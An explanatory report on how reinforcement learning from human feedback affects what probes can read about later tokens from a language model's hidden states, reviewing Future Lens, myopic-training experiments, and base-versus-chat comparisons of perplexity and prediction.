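# How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes what a language model's hidden states reveal about its later words

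## What are hidden states, and what does RLHF do to a model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, repeating these steps to write text. The numbers inside the network at each step also carry some information about tokens that will appear several steps later, and the amount seems to depend on how developers trained the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) appears to affect this amount. RLHF raises the probability of answers that people prefer, and it helped turn raw text predictors into chat assistants.

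### From a passage to its next token

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", with the three-token continuation "New York City". The paper studies GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion adjustable weights.

The network first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then updates these vectors in a series of layers, 28 in GPT-J. In each layer, an attention step updates the vector at each position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. A hidden state is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position. In GPT-J it holds 4,096 numbers. The state at "in" can draw on the earlier tokens "Madison", "Square" and "Garden", but no state can draw on later tokens.

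A decoder converts the last layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for each of the 50,400 entries in GPT-J's vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and in the example "New" should have most of the probability.

The program still needs a rule for picking a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that searching for highly probable continuations made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fall into repetitive loops, while drawing at random from the full distribution made the text drift into nonsense. They attributed the nonsense to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that each have a tiny probability but together come up too often.

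Their remedy was nucleus sampling. At each step the program finds the smallest set of tokens, called the nucleus, whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. It discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws a token from the nucleus. In an invented example, "New" has probability 0.85, "Manhattan" has 0.08, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.07. With p = 0.9, only "New" and "Manhattan" remain, and their probabilities rise to about 0.91 and 0.09. Where many continuations are plausible, the nucleus can reach a thousand tokens. A separate setting, the temperature, concentrates probability on the most likely tokens when it is below 1.

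The sampling rule partly determines how surprising a model's own text is. The same weights can produce predictable text under one rule and erratic text under another, so any measurement of how well a model's hidden states predict its later words depends on the rule used to generate those words.

### From base model to chat model

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. It can continue a web page, but it hasn't been trained to answer questions helpfully. Everything developers do after the base stage is called post-training. The standard outline of RLHF comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

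The researchers first had about 40 contractors write sample answers, then trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. This supervised fine-tuning keeps the old objective of predicting the next token and changes only the training text, which now consists of demonstrations of good answers.

Next came a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs with a winner and a loser. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises

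−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitted this way, the difference between two scores stands for the log odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. The target is noisy, since the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning used the scores. The model received one of some 31,000 prompts, wrote a complete answer and got the reward model's number for it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the weights towards answers with higher scores. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model, so that the quantity to maximise was, in its basic form,

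r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the imitation-trained model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as probable as it was under the imitation-trained model, the penalty is about 2.3β. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

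Two features of this last stage could affect what hidden states hold. The model now trains on text it wrote itself, whereas base training used text that already existed. And one score covers the whole answer, so how an answer ends affects whether training makes its first words more or less likely.

RLHF recipes vary, which affects what a comparison between a tuned model and its base model can show. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares tuned models, including Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with their base models. According to Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), the earlier versions of Llama 2 Chat used only rejection sampling, in which the developers draw several answers to a prompt, select the ones the reward model scores highest and fine-tune on them as if they were demonstrations. Meta later added PPO on top of that. Only the largest model, with 70 billion weights, produced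 the answers for rejection sampling, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the selected answers. A small Llama 2 chat model has therefore partly learned by imitating a larger one, so a difference between it and its base model need not come from reinforcement learning itself.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises the method as adjusting the language model directly through a loss on preferences. DPO does not use a separately trained reward model.

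### Reading a later token from a hidden state

Researchers usually train a linear probe to find out whether the state at "in" contains information about "York" or "City". The probe is a linear classifier that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Researchers collect many pairs of a hidden state and the token that appeared a fixed number of tokens later. They fit the matrix on most of the pairs, keeping the language model frozen, and test it on the rest.

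The probes are restricted to linear classifiers because a powerful classifier could compute the later token from limited context, and its success would then reflect its own computation more than anything in the state. Even a linear probe should be compared with a reasonable baseline, since some later tokens are easy to guess from very little information.

Let t be the position of the last token the model has read, here "in". The model predicts the next token, x(t+1), from its hidden state at position t. Offset n means the token n places after that one, x(t+1+n), so n = 0 is ordinary next-token prediction and the interesting cases start at n = 1. Pal and colleagues and Li and colleagues both count distance this way.

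| Token to predict from the state at "in" | Position | Offset n | Steps k from the current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | x(t+1) | 0 | 1 |
| York | x(t+2) | 1 | 2 |
| City | x(t+3) | 2 | 3 |

Other papers, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), count from the current position, as in the last column, so k = n + 1. *Internal Planning in Language Models* writes τ for this distance. "Two tokens ahead" may therefore mean "York" in one paper and "City" in another. Accuracy usually falls with distance, so a reader who misses this difference will misjudge how the papers' results compare.

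A successful probe also doesn't prove that a model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens from one hidden state because the text is so regular, but continuing the series takes no planning.

### Why a next-token predictor would hold anything about later tokens

At the position of "in", the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the next word, "New", so it is not obvious why the hidden state there should contain anything about "City".

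Training pushes each hidden state to be useful for later predictions as well as its own, because the total loss is a sum over all positions and later positions read earlier states through attention. When a model in training gives too little probability to "City", the correction reaches the weights through the computation at the position making that prediction and also, by flowing back through attention, through the computation at the earlier word "in".

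Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a hidden state could come to contain useful information about later tokens, and a probe could succeed in either case. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at position t because it will be useful at later positions, even though it is irrelevant to the next token and computing it may make the next-token prediction worse. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. For example, a state that represents New York as a place makes "New" likely, and the same representation would then help predict "York" and "City".

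Wu and colleagues told the two apart using what they call myopic training, in which the loss at each position no longer sends corrections into the states at earlier positions. Later positions can still read those states, but training never adjusts an earlier state to make it more useful to them. If the myopic model ends up with a much higher loss than an ordinary one, the ordinary model was relying on pre-caching. They call this difference in loss the myopia gap.

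They first tested this on an artificial task designed to make pre-caching useful. At each position, the model received a random number x and a switch. It had to return x if the switch was off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions if it was on. That sum is hard to compute all at once but easy if each earlier position has already computed its own sine. Small two-layer models with ordinary training learned to compute the sines in advance. Probes found sin(10x) in the state after the first layer at the position where the model received x, although the correct answer at that position never depended on it. A linear probe could not have computed the sine from x, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relation.

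The behaviour persisted when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. At that setting, the ordinary model reached a normalised loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model, and a model that always returned zero would have scored 1.26. So transformers, the type of network behind all these models, can learn to prepare for later positions even when the preparation is usually never used.

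The results were different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model of the same design that could not read earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its states were never trained to serve later positions. Another model read its past from the ordinary model's frozen states and optimised only its present prediction. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the present prediction to help with later tokens. At this size, breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit of context.

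Model size changes the balance somewhat. In open Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap grew with size from the 70-million-weight model upwards, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at the top of that range. These runs started from checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training, so the results are not strictly comparable with those for GPT-2, and the passages were again only 64 tokens long. The kind of text also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that information about later tokens faded steadily with distance on one synthetic task but stayed comparatively high on another, where working backwards from the end helps.

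None of the models in the myopic experiments had gone through RLHF, which could make later words easier to predict from hidden states in two ways. Because RLHF scores the whole answer, it might train the model to store more information about later words in its hidden states. Alternatively, the tuned model might simply write more predictable text, so a probe would do better even if the states held information about words no further ahead. Li and colleagues found that probes do predict later tokens more accurately for an RLHF model than for its base model when each continues with its own text, but either explanation could account for this result. Does RLHF change how much a model's current hidden state reveals about its later words, and if so, why?

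## How do researchers measure what a hidden state says about later tokens?

To measure look-ahead, researchers need a method for turning one hidden state into a guess about a later token, and the choice of method changes the result. *Future Lens* (Pal et al.) tested four methods on the same GPT-J hidden states. In the middle of the network, accuracy at n = 1 ranged from about 20% to nearly 50%, depending on the method.

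### Four ways to decode one state

The most direct method is a linear map from the state to the vocabulary. Write h(l, t) for the hidden state at layer l and position t, and y(t+n) for the distribution that GPT-J computes n positions later, which is its prediction for the token x(t+1+n). Pal and colleagues trained a linear function g so that

softmax( g( h(l, t) ) ) ≈ y(t+n),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. If position t holds "in" and n = 1, the target is the distribution GPT-J computes once "New" is in its input, which favours "York". Each of the 28 layers needed its own map for each n from 0 to 3.

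A variant reuses GPT-J's decoder. A linear function f maps the state to another hidden state, the one that the last layer, L, will produce n positions later:

f( h(l, t) ) ≈ h(L, t+n).

The decoder then converts this predicted state into token probabilities. The map that predicts the state has about 17 million adjustable numbers (4,096 × 4,096), compared with about 206 million (4,096 × 50,400) for the map to the vocabulary. The two methods performed about equally well, though the one using the decoder did marginally better near the last layers.

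Pal and colleagues also used GPT-J's own layers to decode the state. They ran the model on an unrelated prompt c of m tokens, such as "Tell me something about", and replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer l with the state from "in". The layers above l then worked on the transplanted state. The altered run predicts

G( c ‖ h(l, m) := h(l, t) ),

where G is the model and the part after the double bar is the replacement. Nothing in the prompt concerns New York, so if this run produces "New", the information came from the transplanted state.

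For later tokens the formula has an extra input:

G( c + [x(t+1), …, x(t+n)] ‖ h(l, m) := h(l, t) ).

The altered run also receives "New" when the target is "York" and "New York" when the target is "City", whereas the linear maps receive only the state.

A fixed prompt may fail to bring out information that the state contains. Pal and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors that need not correspond to any words. They froze GPT-J and learned a separate prompt for each layer, adjusting the vectors to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered run's distribution and the original y(t+n). This divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

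| Method | What the researchers trained | Input when the target is "York" | Accuracy at n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | A map with 50,400 outputs | The state at "in" | about 25% |
| Linear map to a later final-layer state | A map with 4,096 outputs | The state at "in" | about 25% |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | Nothing | The state at "in", then "New" | about 20% |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | Ten vectors | The state at "in", then "New" | over 48% |

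The learned prompt's figure is the paper's headline result. The other three figures are for layer 14, where the learned prompt did best. Each is an average of the paper's results for short and long tokens, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the test set.

### What the 48% depends on

The text came from the Pile, which was also GPT-J's training data. Pal and colleagues sampled 100,000 token positions to train the linear maps, used 10,000 of those for the learned prompts, and tested every method on another 1,000. Test positions had an average of 535 tokens before them. A method's accuracy is how often its most probable token matches GPT-J's own most probable token at the later position, which may differ from the token in the document.

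The learned prompt was most accurate at the last layer for the next token (n = 0) and at the middle layers for later tokens. One plausible reason is that the last layers turn the state into a prediction of one particular token, which makes other information harder to recover. In the paper's example prompt, "Marty McFly from", the state at "from" decodes to place names such as "Australia" in the early layers, to "movie" in later ones, and to "Back to the Future" at layer 25.

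Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which raises the scores. Such positions are more common inside names, stock phrases and half-finished words than at points where many different words could come next. Where the next token is easy to predict, the one after it often is too, and the learned prompt was more accurate where GPT-J was more confident. The 48% therefore applies to the more predictable part of ordinary text, and a random sample of positions would probably give a lower figure. The filter would also complicate a comparison between two models, because they predict correctly at different positions and so would be tested on different sets.

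On names that span several tokens, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at n = 1, 2 and 3, similar to or slightly below its scores on the whole test set, so names alone don't explain the result. It gained most over the linear maps when the last context token was lowercase with a space before it, usually the start of a word. On those tokens it scored 51.9%, compared with 26.4% for the map to the vocabulary and 20.8% for the map to a later state.

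When the altered run predicts "City", its input already includes "New York", so the prediction may rely heavily on those two tokens. The slow decline from 44% to 37% therefore doesn't show that the state contains almost as much about "City" as about "York". To measure how quickly the information in a single state fades, a researcher needs a method that receives only that state.

### What could a probe score without the state's help?

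A unigram baseline ignores the context and always guesses the most frequent tokens, such as a comma or "the". Any linear probe can match this baseline without using the hidden state. The probe typically has the form softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. If W is zero, the output is the same for every state, and training will set b to reproduce the token frequencies. Therefore, only accuracy above the baseline can come from the state.

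A bigram baseline guesses each token from the one before it, using counts of adjacent pairs. Pal and colleagues built theirs from 900,000 Pile documents, and it reached 20.1% at n = 1. If it guesses "York" from "New", as the name suggests, it is a good comparison for the transplant methods. The learned prompt is the same every time, so if the transplanted state contained nothing useful, the output could depend only on "New", and the method could not beat the best possible bigram model. Most of the gap between 20.1% and 48% should then come from the state. Some could come from the selection of positions, because a bigram model built only for predictable passages might score above 20.1%.

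The fixed prompt scored about the same as the bigram baseline, even though it received both "New" and the hidden state. A learned prompt can evidently recover information that an unsuitable one misses, so a low score does not prove that the state lacks information about later tokens. There is no comparable baseline for n = 2 and n = 3, since such a baseline would have to predict from two or three preceding tokens.

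A probe can score well by learning the task itself, and baselines do not measure how much this contributes to its score. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed a way to measure it, using probes that predict grammatical properties such as a word's part of speech. They paired each real task with a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Garden" might always count as a verb, for example, and "quickly" as a noun. A probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising which label goes with each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In an invented example, a probe with 97% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence about what the hidden states encode.

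Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes were not selective when applied to ELMo, an earlier language model. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second layer, but much less selective. The layer at which information appears to "peak" can therefore depend on the probe as well as the model.

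*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang design their control tasks. In real language, context decides whether "love" is a noun or a verb, whereas in a control task the word always has the same label. The best strategy for a control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words, which is quite unlike what the real task requires.

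The critique matters especially for learned prompts. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the model, and it scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the most selective by another of the paper's tests. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states can't help a probe learn random labels. A state that clearly identifies the word can make even an arbitrary label easy to learn, so high accuracy on a control task may come from a state that is easy to use and not only from a probe that memorises.

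A probe for later tokens needs controls suited to its task. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied the mapping from *Future Lens* to the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of the following word. A model about to write "an" at n = 0 should therefore already have some information about a word such as "apple" at n = 1. The study restricts the probe to orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or reflect a state but not stretch it. This limits what the probe can learn by itself. At the peak in late layers, the following word was among the probe's five best guesses about 90% of the time, far more often than for matched examples with random tokens.

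That 90% isn't comparable with the 48% in *Future Lens*, because it allows five guesses instead of one. The comparison with random tokens is more informative, since the probe and the offset are the same in both conditions. It shows that how much information the hidden state contains about the token at n = 1 depends on whether the next token requires it. The late peak also means that the middle layers aren't always the best ones to probe.

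*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids training a probe on later tokens altogether. Its authors argue that probe scores depend on how complex the chosen target is, and that such scores need not track the real amount of information even in simple controlled settings. They train a network to compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, with the aim of reconstructing the states. They then count how often code a for the states before the output occurs together with code b for the states at a later position, and compute the mutual information:

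I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero when the codes are independent and grows as one code becomes more useful for guessing the other. Compression discards detail, and the number of codes limits the size of the sum, so the authors compare values only within one experiment. The method averages over many prompts, so it can't show what a particular state contains. It works well for comparing distances on a single task, but less well for ranking two models whose states need separate compression.

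### How far ahead does the information reach?

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for large recent models on general text. Ma and Rui had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue 1,200 passages from the Pile with greedy decoding, and stored the hidden states. For each layer and each distance k, they trained a separate linear probe, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the token generated k steps after the current position from the hidden state h. They used 1,000 passages for training and 200 for evaluation.

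Accuracy fell steadily as k grew. At k = 8, or n = 7, the probe did no better than the unigram baseline at any layer of any of the three models, whether it was scored on its top guess or its top five. Ma and Rui conclude that information about distant tokens is not a general feature of hidden states, and they use the result as a negative control for an experiment on rhyming couplets.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because the probe had little training data for its size. The 200 evaluation passages supplied about 21,000 tokens, so the 1,000 training passages must have supplied roughly 105,000. The probe's matrix has between about 0.8 and 1.4 billion parameters, depending on the model. The probe can learn to recognize common tokens in advance, but its training data contain very few examples of most of the vocabulary. It may therefore miss weak or unusual traces of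 a token eight steps ahead that more training data would reveal. The experiment does show that a token at that distance is harder to read from the hidden state than the next few tokens.

Training probes on more text is easier with small models. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used linear probes at 20 offsets on models trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. Each probe trained for 20,000 steps on the same text as the model. The study compares several training objectives, and one of its models predicts several tokens at once through separate output branches. For that model, the study probed the last state before the branches divide, because it contains the most information about later tokens. Probing a state from one branch could have underestimated how much the model encodes about later tokens.

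Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, tested much longer distances, using numbers instead of words. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to guess the heights of random adults in the UK, one after another. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses under greedy decoding, with each sequence starting from a different height. The researchers then used LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict later guesses from the hidden states. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the later guesses that the regression accounts for, at distances of up to 172 tokens, or about 58 guesses.

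R² was above zero at almost every layer but dropped steeply with distance, in line with Ma and Rui's result on ordinary text. Yan and colleagues then measured R² at different points in the sequence, always predicting eight tokens ahead. Counting from the comma after a guess, the eighth token is the third guess to come. The hidden state predicted this number less well early in a sequence, but R² later rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen. R² therefore depends on how much the model has already written as well as on distance.

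Yan and colleagues propose that a prompt written by a person differs from text the model would produce, so many continuations are plausible at first. As the model's own output fills the context, fewer remain plausible and an early state better predicts what follows. Repetition may be a simpler explanation. Holtzman and colleagues showed with GPT-2 that greedy decoding can cause repetitive loops, and in a repetitive sequence the third number ahead is easy to predict from the current one. Yan and colleagues asked the model for independent guesses to reduce such patterns, but it may not have produced them. Each regression at a fixed position also had only 69 examples and thousands of inputs, so it could fit well partly by chance, although the LASSO penalty limits this. They did not test free text, which they name as the main limitation.

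*Internal Planning in Language Models* found that how quickly hidden states lost information about later tokens depended mainly on the task. Training a model to predict several tokens at once only modestly reduced its focus on nearby tokens. A comparison between a base model and an RLHF model therefore has to account for the kind of text each one writes, as well as how far ahead the later token is.

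## What did the direct comparison of base and RLHF models find?

Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B, a base model with seven billion weights, with the RLHF version that Meta built from it. They found that probes predict the RLHF model's later words better than they predict the base model's. The comparison dates from July 2024 and both models from 2023, so the result describes an early generation of open chat models.

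### The probe experiment

Li and colleagues took prompts from two datasets, using 100,000 tokens from each. The Pile provided ordinary documents to continue. Anthropic Helpful, a collection of conversations between people and an AI assistant, provided requests of the kind that RLHF models learn to answer. The researchers used probes to predict the token at offset n = 1, 2 or 3 from the hidden state at layer 28 of the model's 32.

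The comparison of base and RLHF models followed the method of Pal and colleagues' *Future Lens* but changed what counts as a correct prediction. In *Future Lens*, a prediction was correct if it matched GPT-J's most probable token at a later position in an existing document. In the comparison, it had to match the token that a model had generated, so the two papers' accuracies aren't comparable.

In an invented example, the base model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "the heart of Manhattan", and the RLHF model continues it with "New York City". In the own-text test at n = 1, a probe on the base model's state at "in" must predict "heart", and a probe on the RLHF model's state must predict "York". The cross-model test swaps these targets, so the probe on the base model's state must predict "York" and the probe on the RLHF model's state must predict "heart".

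| Hidden states from | Text to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its own | Lower accuracy of the two own-text tests |
| RLHF model | Its own | Higher accuracy of the two own-text tests |
| Base model | The RLHF model's | Higher accuracy of the two cross-model tests |
| RLHF model | The base model's | Lower accuracy of the two cross-model tests |

Li and colleagues report the accuracies only in a chart, so these results give the direction of the differences but not their size. They mention no exception for either set of prompts or any of the three offsets. If the own-text result holds for the Pile prompts, the RLHF model's advantage isn't limited to conversations.

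They present the own-text result as a basic measure of "thinking ahead". They combine it with the discovery of anchor spans, passages that recur across many answers to one prompt, to argue that RLHF models follow an implicit blueprint. But they explain the probe result itself more modestly, saying that RLHF models can predict their later text more easily because the text they generate is more predictable.

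They infer from the cross-model result that an RLHF model may hold a subset of the information in its base model. On this view, the base model learned to continue many kinds of text, including text like the RLHF model's answers, so its states still help predict those answers. The RLHF model has narrowed to fewer kinds of text, and its states have become less useful for predicting what the base model would write. The same asymmetry could arise if RLHF text were easier for any model to predict.

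### Missing details and controls

Li and colleagues don't say what text the models received in the cross-model test. Both models read the same prompt, but their continuations differ after a few tokens. The natural design is to give the base model the RLHF model's answer token by token and probe its states along the way. The base model would then have "New" in its input before the probe had to predict "City" at n = 1. Alternatively, each model could have read its own continuation while the probe predicted the token at the same position in the other model's text. That task would be much harder, and the result would depend on how similar the two continuations were. Li and colleagues also don't say whether they trained a new probe for each combination of states and text or reused the probes from the own-text test.

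They also don't report the sampling rule for the probe experiment. Their other experiments mostly use nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. If the probe experiment used a lower threshold, both models' text would be more predictable, though not necessarily by the same amount. They also don't say whether they followed Pal and colleagues in keeping only positions where the model's next-token prediction was correct.

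Li and colleagues report no baseline for the probes. A unigram baseline for each model's text would have been especially useful, because the RLHF model uses fewer distinct tokens. When they sampled 100 answers to each of 80 other prompts at p = 0.9, distinct tokens made up 4.03% of the 7B RLHF model's text and 9.34% of the base model's. Guessing frequent tokens without looking at the hidden state may therefore succeed more often on RLHF text, which could explain some of the difference between the probes.

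All the probes read layer 28, near the end of the network. In GPT-J, Pal and colleagues' learned prompts recovered later tokens best from the middle layers. If RLHF moved information about later tokens from the middle layers towards the end, a probe at layer 28 would improve even though the network as a whole held no more of it. Probing all 32 layers would test this.

The probe results also lack repeated runs and error bars. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use several random seeds for training and tuning, which they say would have required too many resources. That is a good reason not to repeat RLHF on a large model, but refitting a linear probe takes little compute.

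The probe experiment covers only one pair of models, although the paper's other experiments include the 70B versions of Llama 2 and a second model family. Testing a pair trained differently could show whether the probe result depends on how Meta trained the 7B chat model, which was partly trained to imitate the 70B one.

### How well do the models predict existing text?

If RLHF narrows the kinds of text that a model can predict, the loss should also be visible in its ordinary next-token predictions. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

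perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity on them is 4.

Li and colleagues measured perplexity on nine collections of text:

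- Wikipedia, the web collection C4, and scientific papers
- BBC news stories and scientific papers published after the models' development
- Humpback, a dataset of instructions and answers
- three sets of conversations with assistants: Anthropic Helpful, Anthropic Harmless and OASST1

The comparison paired the Llama 2 base family with two tuned models built on it, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and the open OLMo base family with an RLHF version of OLMo. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models across the collections.

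The result for web pages is expected, since RLHF no longer trains the model to match such text. The result for conversations is more surprising, because they resemble what the tuned models produce. But the tuned model may be unlikely to write a particular answer even if it is good, because training has moved probability to a few preferred answers and left less for the others. This can raise perplexity considerably. Lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, for example, increases its contribution to the sum of negative logarithms from 4.6 to 9.2.

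To test whether RLHF had made only a surface change and left the old predictive ability intact, Li and colleagues gave the base and RLHF models the same further next-token training, using the training portions of the same nine collections. The RLHF models still had higher perplexity afterwards, including on instructions and conversations. This doesn't show that RLHF erased the ability, because the RLHF models started with higher perplexity and the paper gives no curve of perplexity over training time to show whether they were catching up. Li and colleagues claim only that recovery is not trivial.

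An RLHF model could also have high perplexity just because it puts too much probability on its first choice, even if it still ranks the possible next tokens correctly. Li and colleagues checked this with the Shannon game, in which a model guesses the next token in order of probability until it reaches the correct one. The score is the number of wrong guesses. Changing the temperature alters the probabilities, and therefore the perplexity, but not the order of the tokens, so it can't affect this score.

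The texts came from LAMBADA, a collection of narrative passages for testing whether a model can predict each passage's last word. The RLHF models needed more guesses than the base models at both sizes.

| Llama 2 model | Exact match (%) | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.41 | 7.62 |
| 7B RLHF | 56.70 | 9.99 |
| 70B base | 67.60 | 6.18 |
| 70B RLHF | 66.47 | 8.64 |

The average number of wrong guesses rises by similar amounts at 7B and 70B, but apparently for different reasons. If an exact match means that the correct word came first, all the wrong guesses come from the missed passages. On those passages, the 7B base model would have averaged about 24 wrong guesses and its RLHF version about 23, so the 7B model's loss comes almost entirely from missing more often. At 70B, the share of misses hardly changes, but the correct word ranks lower when the model misses, with the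 average on those passages rising from about 19 wrong guesses to about 26.

Small differences in exact match may not be meaningful. The results have no error bars, and the 70B base model scores slightly below the 7B one, which is odd for a model ten times the size. The 12-point drop at 7B is much larger than that gap, unlike the one-point drop at 70B.

The perplexity and guessing results make one half of the cross-model probe result more believable, namely that the RLHF model's hidden states are a poor guide to the base model's writing. The base model learned to imitate existing documents, and the RLHF model is worse at predicting such documents even one token ahead, so it would be surprising if its hidden states predicted several tokens of the base model's writing well. These tests don't support the half about the model's own text, because they used text that neither model wrote.

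### Do newer models show the same differences?

No published study appears to have repeated the probe comparison on a newer base model and its tuned version. The closest later experiment on generated text, by Ma and Rui, includes a unigram baseline and confidence intervals, which Li and colleagues' study lacks, but it does not compare base models with tuned ones.

*LightMTP* (2026) uses better controls to compare two ways of training base models: ordinary next-token prediction and prediction of several tokens at once. Its probes read the last hidden state and predicted tokens up to 20 steps ahead in a collection of educational web pages. Each distance had up to two million positions, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The study used the same positions for every model and repeated the measurement with three random seeds.

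Probes generally recovered more information about later tokens from the models trained to predict several tokens, but prediction of the next token was often somewhat worse. One of these models, which follows a design from Meta, had the highest accuracy from two to five steps ahead but fell below the ordinary model from twelve steps onwards. Since all the models were given the same text, its predictability can't explain these differences. Training can therefore change how much a probe recovers from hidden states, at least when the training objective directly rewards predicting later tokens. The study includes no RLHF models, so it doesn't show whether RLHF has this effect. The reversal at twelve steps also shows that a test at n = 1, 2 and 3 can establish little about longer distances.

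There is more evidence about the models' outputs. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which searches for the kinds of text on which two models differ, found that perplexity was more than 4 points higher for Llama-7B-Chat than for its base model, and nearly 3 points higher for a DPO-tuned version of OLMo-7B than for its base model. Li and colleagues studied largely the same models, so this finding checks their result more than it extends it to new models.

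*BehaviorBox* also found that the loss is uneven. The Llama base model was better at predicting details of sources and archival formatting, while the chat version was better at many features of narrative style. The tuned OLMo model predicted set phrases such as "have a word with" better than its base model did. A tuned model can thus improve on some existing text while getting worse on average, and an average over a whole corpus can hide both gains and losses. RLHF models could still hold only a subset of the base model's information, because moving probability towards common phrases requires no new information.

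*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) used ranks, as the Shannon game does, to test models' knowledge of specialist fields such as economics. Across six pairs of open models, the base versions generally did better than the chat versions. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 were less accurate than the base versions in every field. The study also found that perplexity was unreliable for judging tuned models' expertise, while the rank-based measure was consistent for both kinds of model. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to check their perplexity results with a guessing game.

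*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) is the broadest test of newer models. It covers 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including members of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 families. Each model received the beginning of a published short story and wrote the next sentence. Sui measured the model's average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token) on its own sentence and on the human author's.

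The ratio of human to model surprisal was about 2 for the base models and usually higher after tuning. It rose significantly in 18 of 22 comparisons, which covered 11 pairs of base and tuned models on two collections of stories. When Sui used perplexity instead of surprisal, the ratio rose in 20. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, for which it rose little or not at all.

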